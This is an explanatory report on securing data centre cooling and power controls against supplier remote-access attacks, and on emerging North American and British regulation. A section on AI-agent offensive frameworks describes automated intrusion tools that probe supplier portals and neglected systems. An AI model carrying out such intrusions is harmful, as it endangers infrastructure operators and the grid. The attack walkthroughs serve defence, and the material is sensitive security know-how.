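The engineer requests access through the operator's work-order system, giving the machine, the fault and the hours. If the stolen password also works on that system, the thief could submit a false request or look for real jobs to exploit, but a request alone does not open a connection.

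A member of site staff then checks that chiller 3 has the fault and calls the manufacturer back on a number already on file. Recognising the engineer's voice is not enough, because it could be faked. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a SANS survey in which one in five respondents had encountered deepfake-assisted deception aimed at site staff. The thief can't use the password to approve the request, but could wait for a genuine job and try to log in during the two hours allowed for it.

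At 2 p.m. the engineer logs in to a personal account with a password and a physical security key. The NCSC recommends a second factor that resists phishing, so that a fake login page can't capture it for reuse. The key stops a thief who has only the password. The thief could still try to persuade the help desk to register a new key, or infect the engineer's laptop and wait for the engineer to log in.

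The broker now connects the engineer to a jump server, a locked-down computer that already has the manufacturer's service software. The engineer sees its screen and controls it from the laptop, but the laptop has no direct network path to the chiller, so malware can't spread directly from the laptop to the controls. A thief with only the password can't get this far unless a flaw in the broker lets them skip the second check. A thief who has taken over the laptop could still see the same screen and type commands.

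For these two hours, the inner firewall lets the jump server communicate only with chiller 3's controller. This restriction matters because, according to SANS, VPNs and multi-factor authentication confirm who is connecting but not what they do or which devices they use. Some firewalls can also distinguish commands that read data from commands that change settings. The password alone gives no access to the controller. Someone using the infected laptop could stop chiller 3 or change its settings, but could reach the other chillers only if chiller 3's controller can communicate with them.

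The system records the vendor's session while a technician watches, and the technician can end it at any time. If a thief tries a stolen password without the key, the operator can tell from the failed logins that the password may have been stolen. Recording can't prevent a sudden attack through an infected laptop, because stopping a chiller may take only one command, but it does give investigators a reliable account of what happened.

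At 4 p.m. the system closes the connection and removes the firewall rule. Staff may need to approve a short extension if the engineer is installing firmware, because interrupting the installation could leave the controller unusable. Tosi's *The Weakest Link in OT Security* (2026) reports that one in three of the 77 large American companies it surveyed took hours or longer to withdraw access after a job, and one in eight took days or weeks. Tosi sells remote access equipment, and the sample is small.

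After the cut-off, the password again gives no access to the chiller. Any settings the thief changed through the infected laptop would stay changed, so staff should compare the controller's configuration with a saved copy before returning the chiller to normal service.

### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, can send plant readings to suppliers without letting any network traffic back in. The hardware enforces the direction, typically with a light transmitter on one side, a receiver on the other and no return path, so staff can't accidentally reverse it by changing a setting, as they could with a firewall.

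NCSC recommends copying the control network's historian, the database that stores past readings, to the buffer zone over a one-way link. Office staff and billing systems can then use the copy without connecting to the control network, and suppliers could do the same. In Poland, attackers reached a heating plant through a link for exchanging data with the grid operator. If the operator needed only readings from the plant, a one-way gateway would have closed that route.

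A chiller manufacturer could use the copied readings to notice a failing compressor, but could not restart the chiller, change a setting or install an update. Those jobs still require a timed session or a visit. An outward diode also cannot deliver a utility's request to cut demand. An operator could add a second diode for incoming messages, but NCSC advises against a pair of diodes that relies on ordinary software on the trusted side to process untrusted messages. A flaw in that software could let an attacker in.

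Suppliers that can't send an update over the network might also switch to a riskier method, such as sending a technician with a laptop or USB drive. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24 per cent of respondents named removable media, a category that includes engineering laptops, as a way in for attackers, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Staff need to check these devices for malware before connecting them.

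Diodes are also useful during an attack. The operator can cut every other connection and still send readings out, so people elsewhere can see what the plant is doing.

### Physical backstops

An attacker might still get past the broker, the firewalls and the login checks. Cyber-informed engineering, which the US government's Idaho National Laboratory promotes, therefore builds protection into the design of the plant. Engineers identify the worst physical outcomes and try to make them impossible, or at least much less harmful, even if an attacker controls the software. NIST also recommends considering protections such as relief valves and manual valves.

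| Backstop | Possible use at a data centre | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired trip | A pressure or temperature switch stops a compressor without going through its main controller | An attacker may deliberately trigger it to cause an outage |
| Local manual control | A switch on the panel takes a pump out of remote control | Someone has to be there and know how to use it |
| Fixed limit | A mechanical stop prevents a cooling valve from closing completely | Harmful changes within the limit remain possible |
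| Programming key | A key switch on a PLC stops anyone from loading a new program remotely | Ordinary commands, such as stopping a pump, may still work |

In the earlier example, the coolant in a 130 kW rack warmed by 20 degrees in 30 seconds. If a fixed limit, such as a mechanical stop, had kept enough water flowing to remove half the heat, the same rise would have taken a minute. If the processors had then slowed to half power, the temperature would have stopped rising.

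Limits on how fast a setting can change would also give staff more time. Michael Hoffman, who wrote SANS's report on AI threats, recommends such limits for AI systems that adjust industrial equipment, along with checks that reject unsafe values and human approval for safety-related changes. According to Help Net Security, 26 per cent of the operational AI systems in the survey could send data or commands back to the controls, mostly through the cloud, and respondents didn't know whether another 26 per cent could. A supplier's AI service that adjusts cooling is a form of vendor remote access that may always be connected.

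The same checks could limit what an intruder could do through an engineer's connection. Suppose the cooling water is normally at 25 °C, the alarm is set at 27 °C and the highest permitted setting is 35 °C. If the setting can rise by only one degree every ten minutes, staff would have 80 minutes between the alarm and the upper limit. An attacker might be able to remove a limit stored in the chiller's own controller, so the limit should be stored in a separate device that nobody can change remotely.

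Protecting equipment can conflict with protecting the grid. Disconnecting a 500 MW campus in a single trip might save its hardware but would cause a sudden loss of load. Twenty separate 25 MW blocks, each with its own sensors, would be less likely to disconnect together. NIST also warns that losing network communications can trigger a fail-safe shutdown. Operators should find out whether their equipment would shut down this way before they need to disconnect a network to remove an intruder.

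Using different disconnection limits at different sites could reduce the risk of many sites failing together. In Northern Virginia in 2024, counters that track voltage dips disconnected about 1,260 MW at the third dip. An almost identical sequence in 2026 had no more than four dips in any 60-second period. If operators had spread the 1,260 MW evenly among limits of three, four, five and six dips a minute, about 315 MW would have disconnected at the third dip and another 315 MW at the fourth. The remaining 630 MW would have stayed on the grid, assuming no other protection disconnected it. Operators would have to choose these limits with the utility and check that each site's batteries could withstand the extra dips.

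Different settings offer less protection against an attacker who can change them all with one login, so the sites would also need separate passwords.

Manual control is easy to overestimate. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that every security chief in a small SANS sample expected operations to survive if all office systems were compromised, and 62 per cent expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. But among 696 practitioners, only 15 per cent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 per cent didn't know.

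### Repairs, warranties and workarounds

Approval and identity checks slow repairs. This delay matters less in the densest AI halls, where a remote engineer would probably be too late to prevent overheating even with a permanent link. Automatic protection and on-site staff have to handle the first few minutes. For slower faults, an operator can shorten the delay by registering engineers in advance and keeping someone available at night to approve access.

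NIST warns that typing a password could delay an operator in an emergency, and suggests physical access controls where a login would be unsafe. The NCSC allows for "break-glass" access, which bypasses normal controls in a safety emergency. Any attempt to use it should trigger the highest-priority security alarm, because an attacker would find this access very useful.

Warranties could also be an obstacle, because a cooling supplier might limit cover for equipment that isn't connected to the internet, as some solar manufacturers do. A one-way feed may be enough if the supplier needs only operating data. If the supplier insists on permanent remote control, the operator is in the best position to negotiate before buying the equipment. A company building several large campuses can probably get better terms than a small colocation business.

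Security tools can disrupt old devices. Carl Henriksen, whose company OryxAlign sells network security for buildings, writes in Professional Security that unexpected scans can interrupt the communications of data centre cooling controllers. He recommends passive monitoring, which copies network traffic without sending anything to the controllers. Brokered access is also fairly unlikely to disrupt old equipment, because the stronger login runs on a separate server. NCSC still regards such protection as temporary and wants operators to set a date for replacing obsolete devices.

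These designs add costs, especially for sites that need new firewalls and staff to approve and watch sessions. Replacing several suppliers' tools with one shared system could offset some of these costs. According to Secomea's *Industrial organizations overestimate remote access security, new global report finds* (2026), organisations with three or more remote access tools reported less visibility and more friction. Secomea sells remote access systems and benefits from this conclusion. An operator with a limited budget could start with the connections that can stop the most cooling or power.

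Staff may bypass controls that make their jobs too difficult. For example, a technician might attach a mobile router to a failed chiller so that a contractor can repair it remotely overnight. Rules alone are unlikely to prevent this if official approval takes until morning. The operator needs fast approvals and regular searches for unknown connections, including radio links that don't appear on network diagrams.

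### Thin evidence that the controls work

Most of the evidence on whether these controls reduce incidents comes from surveys, which can't establish cause and effect. In SANS's 2025 survey, half of the reported incidents began with unauthorised external access. Fewer than 15 per cent of organisations had introduced advanced controls such as session recording, access limited to specific devices or real-time approval. The survey doesn't show how many incidents these controls would have prevented.

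In the same year, SANS found that regulated sites had similar incident rates to other sites but almost 50 per cent fewer financial and safety impacts. This suggests that security requirements may limit damage more than they prevent break-ins. Regulated sites may also have more staff or spare equipment, which could explain some of the difference.

Secomea's survey of 400 senior leaders links dedicated remote access platforms to fewer incidents. It also found that only 43 per cent of organisations had full records of vendor sessions. Secomea has a commercial interest in the first finding. The comparison is also unreliable because organisations with many suppliers may have more incidents just because they are larger, and those with poor records may miss some incidents.

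Comparing a site's results before and after it introduces the controls is also difficult, because the number of attacks is changing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that the share of organisations with an incident rose from 22 per cent in 2025 to 34 per cent in 2026. The two most common types of incident, at 31 per cent each, were ransomware and the compromise of accounts shared between office and industrial systems. The finding on shared accounts supports using separate ones but doesn't measure how much they help.

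Real intrusions provide stronger evidence for particular controls. In Ukraine and at Colonial Pipeline, a second login factor would have blocked the simplest use of the stolen logins. Neither case tested a complete system with brokered sessions, access limited to one device and automatic cut-off. The argument for that combination is good, but it rests mainly on how known attacks work, and nobody can yet reliably measure the benefit.

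### Faster attacks by AI agents

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about agentic offensive frameworks, software that uses AI models to automate stages of an intrusion. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA had responded to numerous incidents at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not say how many. It said the tools let attackers move faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target.

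Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes an FBI notice about a tool that is particularly effective at finding neglected systems, including supplier portals. Attackers can also use it to break into a weaker vendor and then move on to its customers. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

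One campaign involved a compromise at ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service companies. According to the FBI notice, the compromise allowed access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a consultancy's blog post that cites Microsoft, says only that the attackers tried to log in to that many. The accounts were for Microsoft's cloud services rather than industrial controls, but the case shows how quickly attackers can try to reach many customers through one supplier.

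Cheap AI agents also make obscurity a weaker defence. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled human attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because their time was scarce, but agents can examine forgotten systems as well. He wants organisations to justify every vendor connection and remove those they don't need. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 44 per cent of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial way in, up from 33 per cent in 2025.

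Patrick Miller of Ampyx Cyber argues that reducing internet exposure is more realistic than patching industrial equipment within days. Suppose staff can update a chiller controller only during an annual shutdown. A patch released at a random time would wait six months on average, whereas staff might be able to close an unnecessary internet connection the same day. Closing it also protects against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

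Patches can't fix every weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* says the attacks often exploit leaked or default passwords and configuration mistakes. In a separate campaign that had begun by March 2026, attackers used the manufacturer's software to connect to exposed industrial controllers, according to Tosi. Few data centre controls are connected directly to the internet, so for most operators the priority would be securing suppliers' permanent links and the computers next to the controls.

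Fast patching still matters for equipment on the boundary. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a trade association's summary of NCSC's annual review, says that even state-linked intrusions often exploited flaws that had patches available. The broker has to accept connections from outside, so it can't be hidden completely. Operators can usually update it without stopping cooling or power, which makes patching within days much more practical than for a chiller.

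Removing exposed systems would also not stop some common attacks. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Timed access has a similar weakness, because two hours would be plenty of time for someone who already controlled the engineer's laptop. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk.

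AI-run attacks are often noisy, which gives defenders a chance to detect them. NCSC suggests placing decoys where no legitimate user would go. A data centre could add a fake chiller controller to its network and treat any attempt to contact it as a sign of intrusion. Roth points out that deciding to take a production system offline can take an hour. Disconnecting a supplier is much less disruptive than stopping the cooling, so an operator could automate the disconnection and have staff investigate afterwards.

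## North American grid rules for data centres

American grid rules do not require data centres to route suppliers' connections through a broker or to close those connections when a job ends. Companies that run power stations and transmission lines have had to meet mandatory cyber security standards for years, but the standards do not cover data centres because they are electricity customers. New standards for the largest sites reached the federal regulator in November 2026, but they deal mainly with engineering data, communications and fault recording.

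### Why customers fell outside the standards

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the bulk power system in the United States. Congress made grid standards enforceable in 2005, and FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them. Industry representatives vote on NERC's drafts, NERC's board adopts them and FERC decides whether to approve them. FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject. Violations can cost a company more than $1 million a day.

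The standards bind only companies on NERC's register, which has categories for businesses such as transmission owners and generator operators but has had none for large electricity customers. According to National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026), the reliability system has generally treated demand as an input and regulated the companies that plan and run the grid to meet it. This made sense when the biggest customers were factories and smelters, whose demand behaved differently from a data centre's.

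The law itself gives FERC authority over all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, so NERC can add data centres to its register without a new act of Congress.

The owner of a 500 MW gas plant has to follow NERC's cyber security standards, but the owner of a 500 MW data centre does not, even though the sudden loss of either would unbalance the grid by the same amount. A data centre campus with its own large generators may have to register as a generator owner, but the standards still would not cover its cooling or UPS controls.

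### What NERC found missing

In March 2026, a NERC working group published *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026). Its main security finding is that no NERC standard requires measures to stop bad actors from accessing and controlling the operational systems of large loads. The group warns that attackers with such control could cause oscillations or disconnect many sites at once.

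One weakness the group describes closely resembles vendor remote access. If the channel between a remote monitoring station and a large site is poorly secured, an intruder might learn how the site operates or send it commands. The group also describes old protocols without strong encryption or authentication, which Claroty found on most of the BMS and UPS devices it surveyed.

Staff vetting is another gap. NERC's critical infrastructure protection standard CIP-004 requires grid companies to verify the identity and check the criminal record of anyone with access to their critical systems. No NERC standard requires such checks on a data centre's control-room staff or on a technician who visits to service its UPS. NERC also requires many of the people who run the grid to be certified, but not the people who run large loads.

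Grid companies must report serious cyber and physical security incidents under two other standards, EOP-004 and CIP-008. Data centre owners have no such duty under NERC's standards. If intruders used one UPS supplier's login at two campuses with different owners, the standards would not require either owner to warn the grid operator. As a result, people might miss the kind of pattern that a shared monitoring service spotted in Denmark in 2023.

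NERC also has no limit that grid companies can use to judge when a forced oscillation, a type of power swing, threatens reliability. A utility could trace an oscillation to a data centre and still have no agreed basis for deciding how urgent it was.

These findings concern what the rules require and do not show that data centres are badly protected. The working group acknowledges that large loads have their own security measures and often says only that something "may be a gap". But the grid operator has no assurance about those measures, because nobody checks them against NERC's standards.

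### The voluntary guideline

NERC published a voluntary guideline in May 2026 on reducing the risks that large loads pose to the grid. Its security recommendations cover data centre owners as well as the grid companies that serve them. An earlier draft of the guideline drew more than 800 comments, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026).

NERC recommends robust segmentation between a site's operational technology and its IT systems, with encryption and authentication for all data exchanges. It also recommends strict controls on remote access to any critical system that could affect the bulk power system. These controls would cover a supplier's remote access to relays or UPS units at a large campus, and perhaps to the chillers.

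Owners should also investigate the security of companies that supply their control systems, network devices and critical software. NERC recommends regular tests for weaknesses in systems that interact with the grid, and an agreed process for installing security updates. It also wants owners to review their security every year and train their staff.

The most useful recommendation for the grid may be the joint incident plan. The data centre and the grid company would agree in advance who does what in a cyber attack and how they communicate, and then test the plan. For example, if several campuses disconnected at once, a grid operator could ask each one whether it suspected an intrusion before letting it reconnect.

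The advice is much less detailed than the NCSC's guidance on remote connections. NERC does not say whether "strict controls" should include a second login factor, a time limit or a recording of each session, so an operator could follow the guideline with a carefully brokered connection or a much weaker one.

Utilities could make the advice binding through the interconnection agreement, the contract under which a site connects to the grid. NERC suggests including the incident plan and later security changes in this agreement, which would let a utility require them as a condition of service. Requirements would still vary from place to place, and a utility that wanted to attract a large customer might be reluctant to ask for more than neighbouring utilities did.

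### From an alert to a federal order

In September 2025, NERC issued its first alert on large loads, asking grid companies how they were handling these loads. The answers showed that most lacked adequate processes. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) says this was only the third Level 3 alert in NERC's 58-year history.

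The alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies:

- Collect detailed data on how each computational load behaves.
- Study how much of this demand the grid could lose or add before it became unstable.
- Redefine which changes at a site require a new study.
- Test sites before they enter service.
- Work with customers to keep sites connected through ordinary faults.
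- Install equipment to record disturbances.
- Set up direct communications with the sites.

None of the actions in the alert concerns cyber security. The alert went to grid companies and put no duties on data centres. The companies only had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report their progress by 3 August, and NERC could not penalise them for leaving the actions undone.

FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on 16 July, required NERC to submit its first standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026. FERC also expected changes to the registration rules by that date and wanted a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already proposed much of this timetable, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary schedule could give.

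POWER Magazine (2026) reports that all five FERC commissioners voted for the order. The evidence behind it came from accidents and included the 2024 event in Virginia and a NERC review of 26 disturbances in Texas, in which cryptocurrency mines lost between 17 and 95 per cent of their demand within milliseconds of a fault. The order does not mention cyber security.

Six days later, Virginia's data centres disconnected again, in the largest such event so far. In an August letter, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, cited the event and urged industry leaders to get the new standards approved on the first ballot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026).

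### Who would have to register

In April, NERC first proposed a single category for sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV or more. After receiving comments, NERC (2026) replaced that proposal in August with separate registrations for owners and operators. A Computational Load Owner owns and maintains the site, and a Computational Load Operator runs it. Both would have to register if the site's total connected load was at least 50 MW and its supply came through equipment connected at 100 kV or more.

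*NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an employee of the utility CenterPoint Energy, explains the reasoning behind the 50 MW threshold. NERC's data put total American data centre load at 79,502 MW by the end of 2027. The 50 MW threshold would cover 68,228 MW of that, or 86 per cent. A 75 MW threshold, which Texas already uses in its own large-load rules, would cover 80 per cent.

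The proposal would therefore leave about 11,300 MW outside the standards, roughly three times the demand that Virginia lost in July 2026. This demand is spread across the country, so an attacker would need to reach many small sites to disconnect much of it. But small sites can matter when they are close together, as they were in Virginia in 2024. Some of the connection points that disconnected there may belong to larger sites that would have to register, because NERC adds up the load across a site's connections.

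Separate registrations for owners and operators suit an industry in which one company often owns a building and another runs it. At a colocation site, however, the landlord may be both owner and operator while a tenant controls the servers, and the tenant's training jobs can cause power swings that the landlord did not plan. The proposed definitions refer to the site as a whole, so a tenant that only rents space may not have to register.

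Suppliers would not have to register just because they maintain equipment remotely. Any future security standard would probably have to apply to them through the owner or operator, which could write the requirements into supplier contracts.

### What the first three standards require

In August, NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) opened three draft standards for comment for 30 days instead of the planned 45. The table gives the drafts' main requirements as described in Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026), an ERCOT presentation.

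| Standard | Duties of data centre companies | Duties of grid companies |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001, on connection, studies and modelling | Cooperate with studies, supply data on how the site disconnects and recovers, and update the data at least every 13 months | Set connection requirements and study new or significantly changed sites |
| CLO-002, on operating data and communications | Supply operating data, follow operating instructions and train staff to receive them by voice | Specify the data they need and maintain a way to speak to each site's operator |
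| CLO-003, on protection and monitoring | Record when major circuit breakers operate and set up a process for changing protection settings | Share the duty to record disturbances, depending on who owns the main transformer |

NERC's drafts contain no cyber security requirements. NERC built them largely from existing standards on connection, operations and protection, which let it write them quickly. It did not draw on its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cyber security.

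CLO-003 could still help investigators after an attack. In an ordinary fault, the voltage dips before a site disconnects. If the records showed that breakers at several campuses had opened without a dip, the grid operator would have good reason to suspect that it was not an accident. Investigators could not tell from the records who sent the command. An intruder who switched UPS units to battery might not operate any of the recorded breakers, although other instruments would show the fall in demand.

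The data that CLO-001 requires will help planners predict when a campus might disconnect, but it would also help an attacker choose which campus to target. Grid companies will hold this data for many sites, so they will need to protect it carefully.

Communications create a similar problem. Under CLO-002, data centres have to follow instructions from grid operators, and the May alert encouraged grid companies to send instructions by voice, through their control systems or by other means. Staff at the data centre have to judge whether a spoken instruction is genuine. An automatic link could give an intruder at the grid company a route into the site's controls, much as a data link led attackers into the Polish heating plant. A data centre can reduce this risk by keeping the link separate from equipment that could disconnect the whole campus.

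The three standards also do not require a data centre to stay connected during a fault. NERC left this to its next set of standards, partly because the technical details are still changing and may differ between regions.

### Phase II and the position in December 2026

Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They still needed approval from NERC's board and from FERC, as Walton (2026) noted in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC had planned to ask its board for approval on 5 December but moved faster. On 2 December, Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC had submitted its proposals to FERC in November.

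Brinckman expected FERC to approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027. They are not binding until FERC approves them, and each has an implementation plan that sets when its duties begin after approval.

PJM sent FERC a separate proposal in November. It would require data centres to stay connected during faults instead of switching to backup generators, according to Infobae's *El mayor operador eléctrico de Estados Unidos propuso reducir a un año* (2026). If FERC approves it, data centres in PJM's region could face these ride-through rules before NERC finishes a standard for the whole continent.

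NERC's ride-through work is the most urgent part of Phase II. A proposal from its working group would set minimum performance requirements for sites during voltage and frequency disturbances, and rules for how their demand recovers afterwards. The group is considering different rules and start dates for sites that already operate or have signed connection agreements.

Another planned proposal would require data centres to report unexpected behaviour, find the cause and prevent a repeat. This could partly close the gap in incident reporting. The owner would have to explain a disconnection caused by an intruder, even if it did not at first suspect an attack. But an intrusion that caused no disturbance might go unreported. A third proposal would make grid companies study what happens when groups of data centres disconnect and reconnect.

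Work on security is further behind. Meier says the large loads group was passing its planned security proposal and white paper to NERC's Security Working Group. The August plans give no details of what a security standard might require. FERC has not ordered NERC to write one, though it could, because the law that lets it order new reliability standards also covers cyber security.

### The vendor access rule that grid companies follow

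NERC classifies the computer systems that run the grid as high, medium or low impact. Since April 2026, the standard CIP-003-9 has required companies to control vendor remote access even at sites with only low-impact systems, such as many substations and smaller power stations. ReliabilityFirst is one of the six regional bodies that help enforce NERC's standards. Its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026) directed companies to the text and implementation plan of CIP-003-9 shortly before the standard took effect.

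The company must have ways to tell when a vendor has remote access, disable that access, and detect known or suspected malicious traffic on the connection, but it can choose its own methods. These requirements are less demanding than the brokered sessions that the NCSC recommends, and they do not include a second login factor or a time limit on the connection.

If the same rule applied to a data centre, the operator would first have to find all its suppliers' connections, including forgotten ones. The duty to disable suppliers' access would help most after a supplier announced a breach, and monitoring might reveal an intruder who spent weeks exploring the network.

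The rule would protect less well against an attacker who already had a technician's password and knew which command to send. NERC's stronger rules for medium- and high-impact systems require multi-factor authentication and an intermediate server much like the NCSC's broker, so they would give better protection against such an attacker.

NERC would have to decide which data centre equipment these rules cover before it could apply any of them. Its existing cyber standards apply to equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The relays and UPS controllers at a 500 MW campus would probably pass this test. Whether the chillers pass might depend on the site, because a large tank of chilled water can keep the racks cool for nearly an hour. A rule based on this test could leave out cooling systems that are essential to the data centre but slow to affect the grid.

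NERC would also have to decide how strict the rules should be. It already rates automatic load-shedding systems as medium impact if they can cut off 300 MW or more as part of a required grid protection scheme. The controls of a 500 MW campus can cut off more than that, but they do not get this rating because they are not part of such a scheme. On size alone, there is a good case for rating the largest campuses as medium impact.

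The low-impact rules are becoming stricter. FERC's *Item E-2, Docket No. RM24-8-000* announces approval of a later version of the standard, CIP-003-11, which adds password protections for remote users and requires companies to detect intrusions. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's January 2026 plan for the CIP standards also recommends wider use of multi-factor authentication and describes third-party operators and low-impact systems outside the stronger standards as a security risk. Data centres that joined at the CIP-003-9 level now would be adopting rules that FERC and NERC already consider incomplete.

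Judging by SANS's 2025 survey, such rules may do more to limit the harm from intrusions than to prevent them. That would still be useful to a data centre, where the main concern is what an intruder can do to the power and cooling.

### The industry's case

PJM wants to study new power stations and large customers together, which it says would cut the time needed from two years to one. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objected in October, telling PJM's board that a combined process might be more complicated and take longer, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*.

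That objection concerns connection studies and does not show that the coalition opposes NERC's standards or security rules, though the same worry about delay could apply to them. A developer that has already bought processors loses money every month it waits for a connection, and new requirements can lengthen the wait. NERC, however, argues in its guideline that reliable designs will let the grid accept more large customers sooner. Both could be right if early projects are delayed while companies learn the rules and later projects connect sooner as a result.

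*NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, the law firm Steptoe's paper on the April draft, warns data centre and cryptocurrency companies of new compliance burdens and a substantial risk of enforcement by FERC. These risks are real, although a law firm that advises such companies has an interest in emphasising them. A company that has never dealt with NERC would need staff to keep evidence, prepare for audits and meet deadlines.

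NERC has already made some concessions, raising the size threshold from 20 to 50 MW and, in the August package, removing computational loads from two older standards so that a company could not break two rules with one mistake. The first standards also avoid detailed technical requirements, which gives companies flexibility but delays the ride-through rules that would do most to prevent another event like those in Virginia.

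The strongest argument for a mandatory cyber security rule is that data centre operators have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people than against harm to their own customers. Operators could argue that they already protect their sites because customers demand it, and a cloud company that suffers a long outage may lose business. But customers mainly care about their own data and service, and a data centre can disturb the grid by switching to backup power without interrupting service to any customer.

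The industry's better argument against copying the CIP standards unchanged is that they were designed for substations, power stations and grid control rooms, while a data centre has thousands of devices that cannot affect the grid on their own. A rule that covered every fan controller would use money and staff time that operators could spend on the few systems able to disconnect a whole campus.

### Federal policy beyond the grid standards

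The 2024 presidential memorandum on critical infrastructure names 16 sectors, none of them specific to data centres. Most large operators fall under information technology or communications. Belonging to a sector mainly gives companies access to government advice and shared threat information, but does not by itself require a data centre to secure its cooling controls or limit a supplier's access.

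The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, mainly for military and intelligence work. It also proposed keeping hardware and software from foreign adversaries out of the infrastructure that supports AI. This could affect which suppliers an operator chooses, but the operator would still need to protect an American supplier's remote connection from attackers using stolen passwords.

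Federal energy policy has focused on connecting data centres to the grid. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider reforms for large loads, and in June 2026 FERC told the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for connecting such loads. Faster connections would bring more large sites onto the grid before any federal security standard for their controls is ready.

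A 2022 law may do more about incident reporting. It directs CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA's 2024 draft would have covered most companies above a certain size in the critical sectors, probably including the big data centre operators. Such reports could help CISA find other victims of the same supplier breach, but they would arrive too late for a grid operator that has minutes to decide whether to let several disconnected campuses reconnect.

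## British and European law on data centres and load control

American grid standards still contain no cyber security duties for data centres. In Britain, a Bill near the end of its passage through Parliament would require operators to protect the computers that control their power and cooling. The European Union already has similar duties in law. Outside contractors are the hardest case for both, because a contractor's account may give access to many sites while its business may fall outside the rules.

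### What the 2024 designation changed

On 12 September 2024 the British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. Its announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, describes this as the first such designation since space and defence in 2015. The new status gave the industry a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other security agencies, and help in reaching the emergency services during a crisis.

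Critical infrastructure status did not impose any duties on data centre operators. In March 2026, the UK government acknowledged in its policy paper *Data centres* that there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience. In its 2024 announcement, the government predicted that the status would deter criminals, but gave no evidence for this.

The policy paper's main example of the danger is an accident in the heatwave of July 2022, when two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed and took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. The paper also reports that ten operators earn 80 per cent of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity. An intruder with access to one operator's central accounts could therefore reach a sizeable part of national capacity.

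### A Bill that is not yet law

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill amends the 2018 NIS Regulations, which already cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords then amended it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered those amendments on 24 November and that the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December.

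The Bill's main duties will need further regulations before they take effect, even after Royal Assent makes it an Act. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists data centres, suppliers and incident reporting among the parts that need these regulations, which ministers will write after consulting the industry. In June 2026 the energy department expected Royal Assent in spring 2027 and the legislation to be in force around that autumn. Until the duties take effect, a British data centre operator has none under the NIS Regulations unless it also provides a service they already cover, such as cloud computing.

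### Which data centres, and what they must do

The Bill measures a site by its rated IT load, the power supplied to its computing equipment in normal operation. Data centres that serve outside customers come within scope at 1 MW, and those that a company runs only for itself at 10 MW. At 130 kW per rack, eight racks would reach the lower threshold and 77 the higher one. Almost any site built for AI would qualify, including a campus with no outside customers.

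Some smaller data centres may matter as much to a hospital or a bank as larger ones do. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Kidron to cover a data centre of any size if Ofcom, the communications regulator, thinks an incident there would have a significant national impact.

The legal definition of a data centre service includes electricity supply, cooling, ventilation and fire control as well as the server halls, so an operator would have to protect its building management system as well as its office network. It would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks and limit the harm from incidents. The later regulations and a statutory code of practice have to supply the detail, such as whether a chiller supplier may keep a permanent connection.

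According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), Ofcom will be the sole regulator of data centres under amendments the government put forward in February 2026. Some older accounts describe joint regulation with a government department. Operators will have three months to register. Ofcom will be able to demand information, interview staff, and enter and inspect sites.

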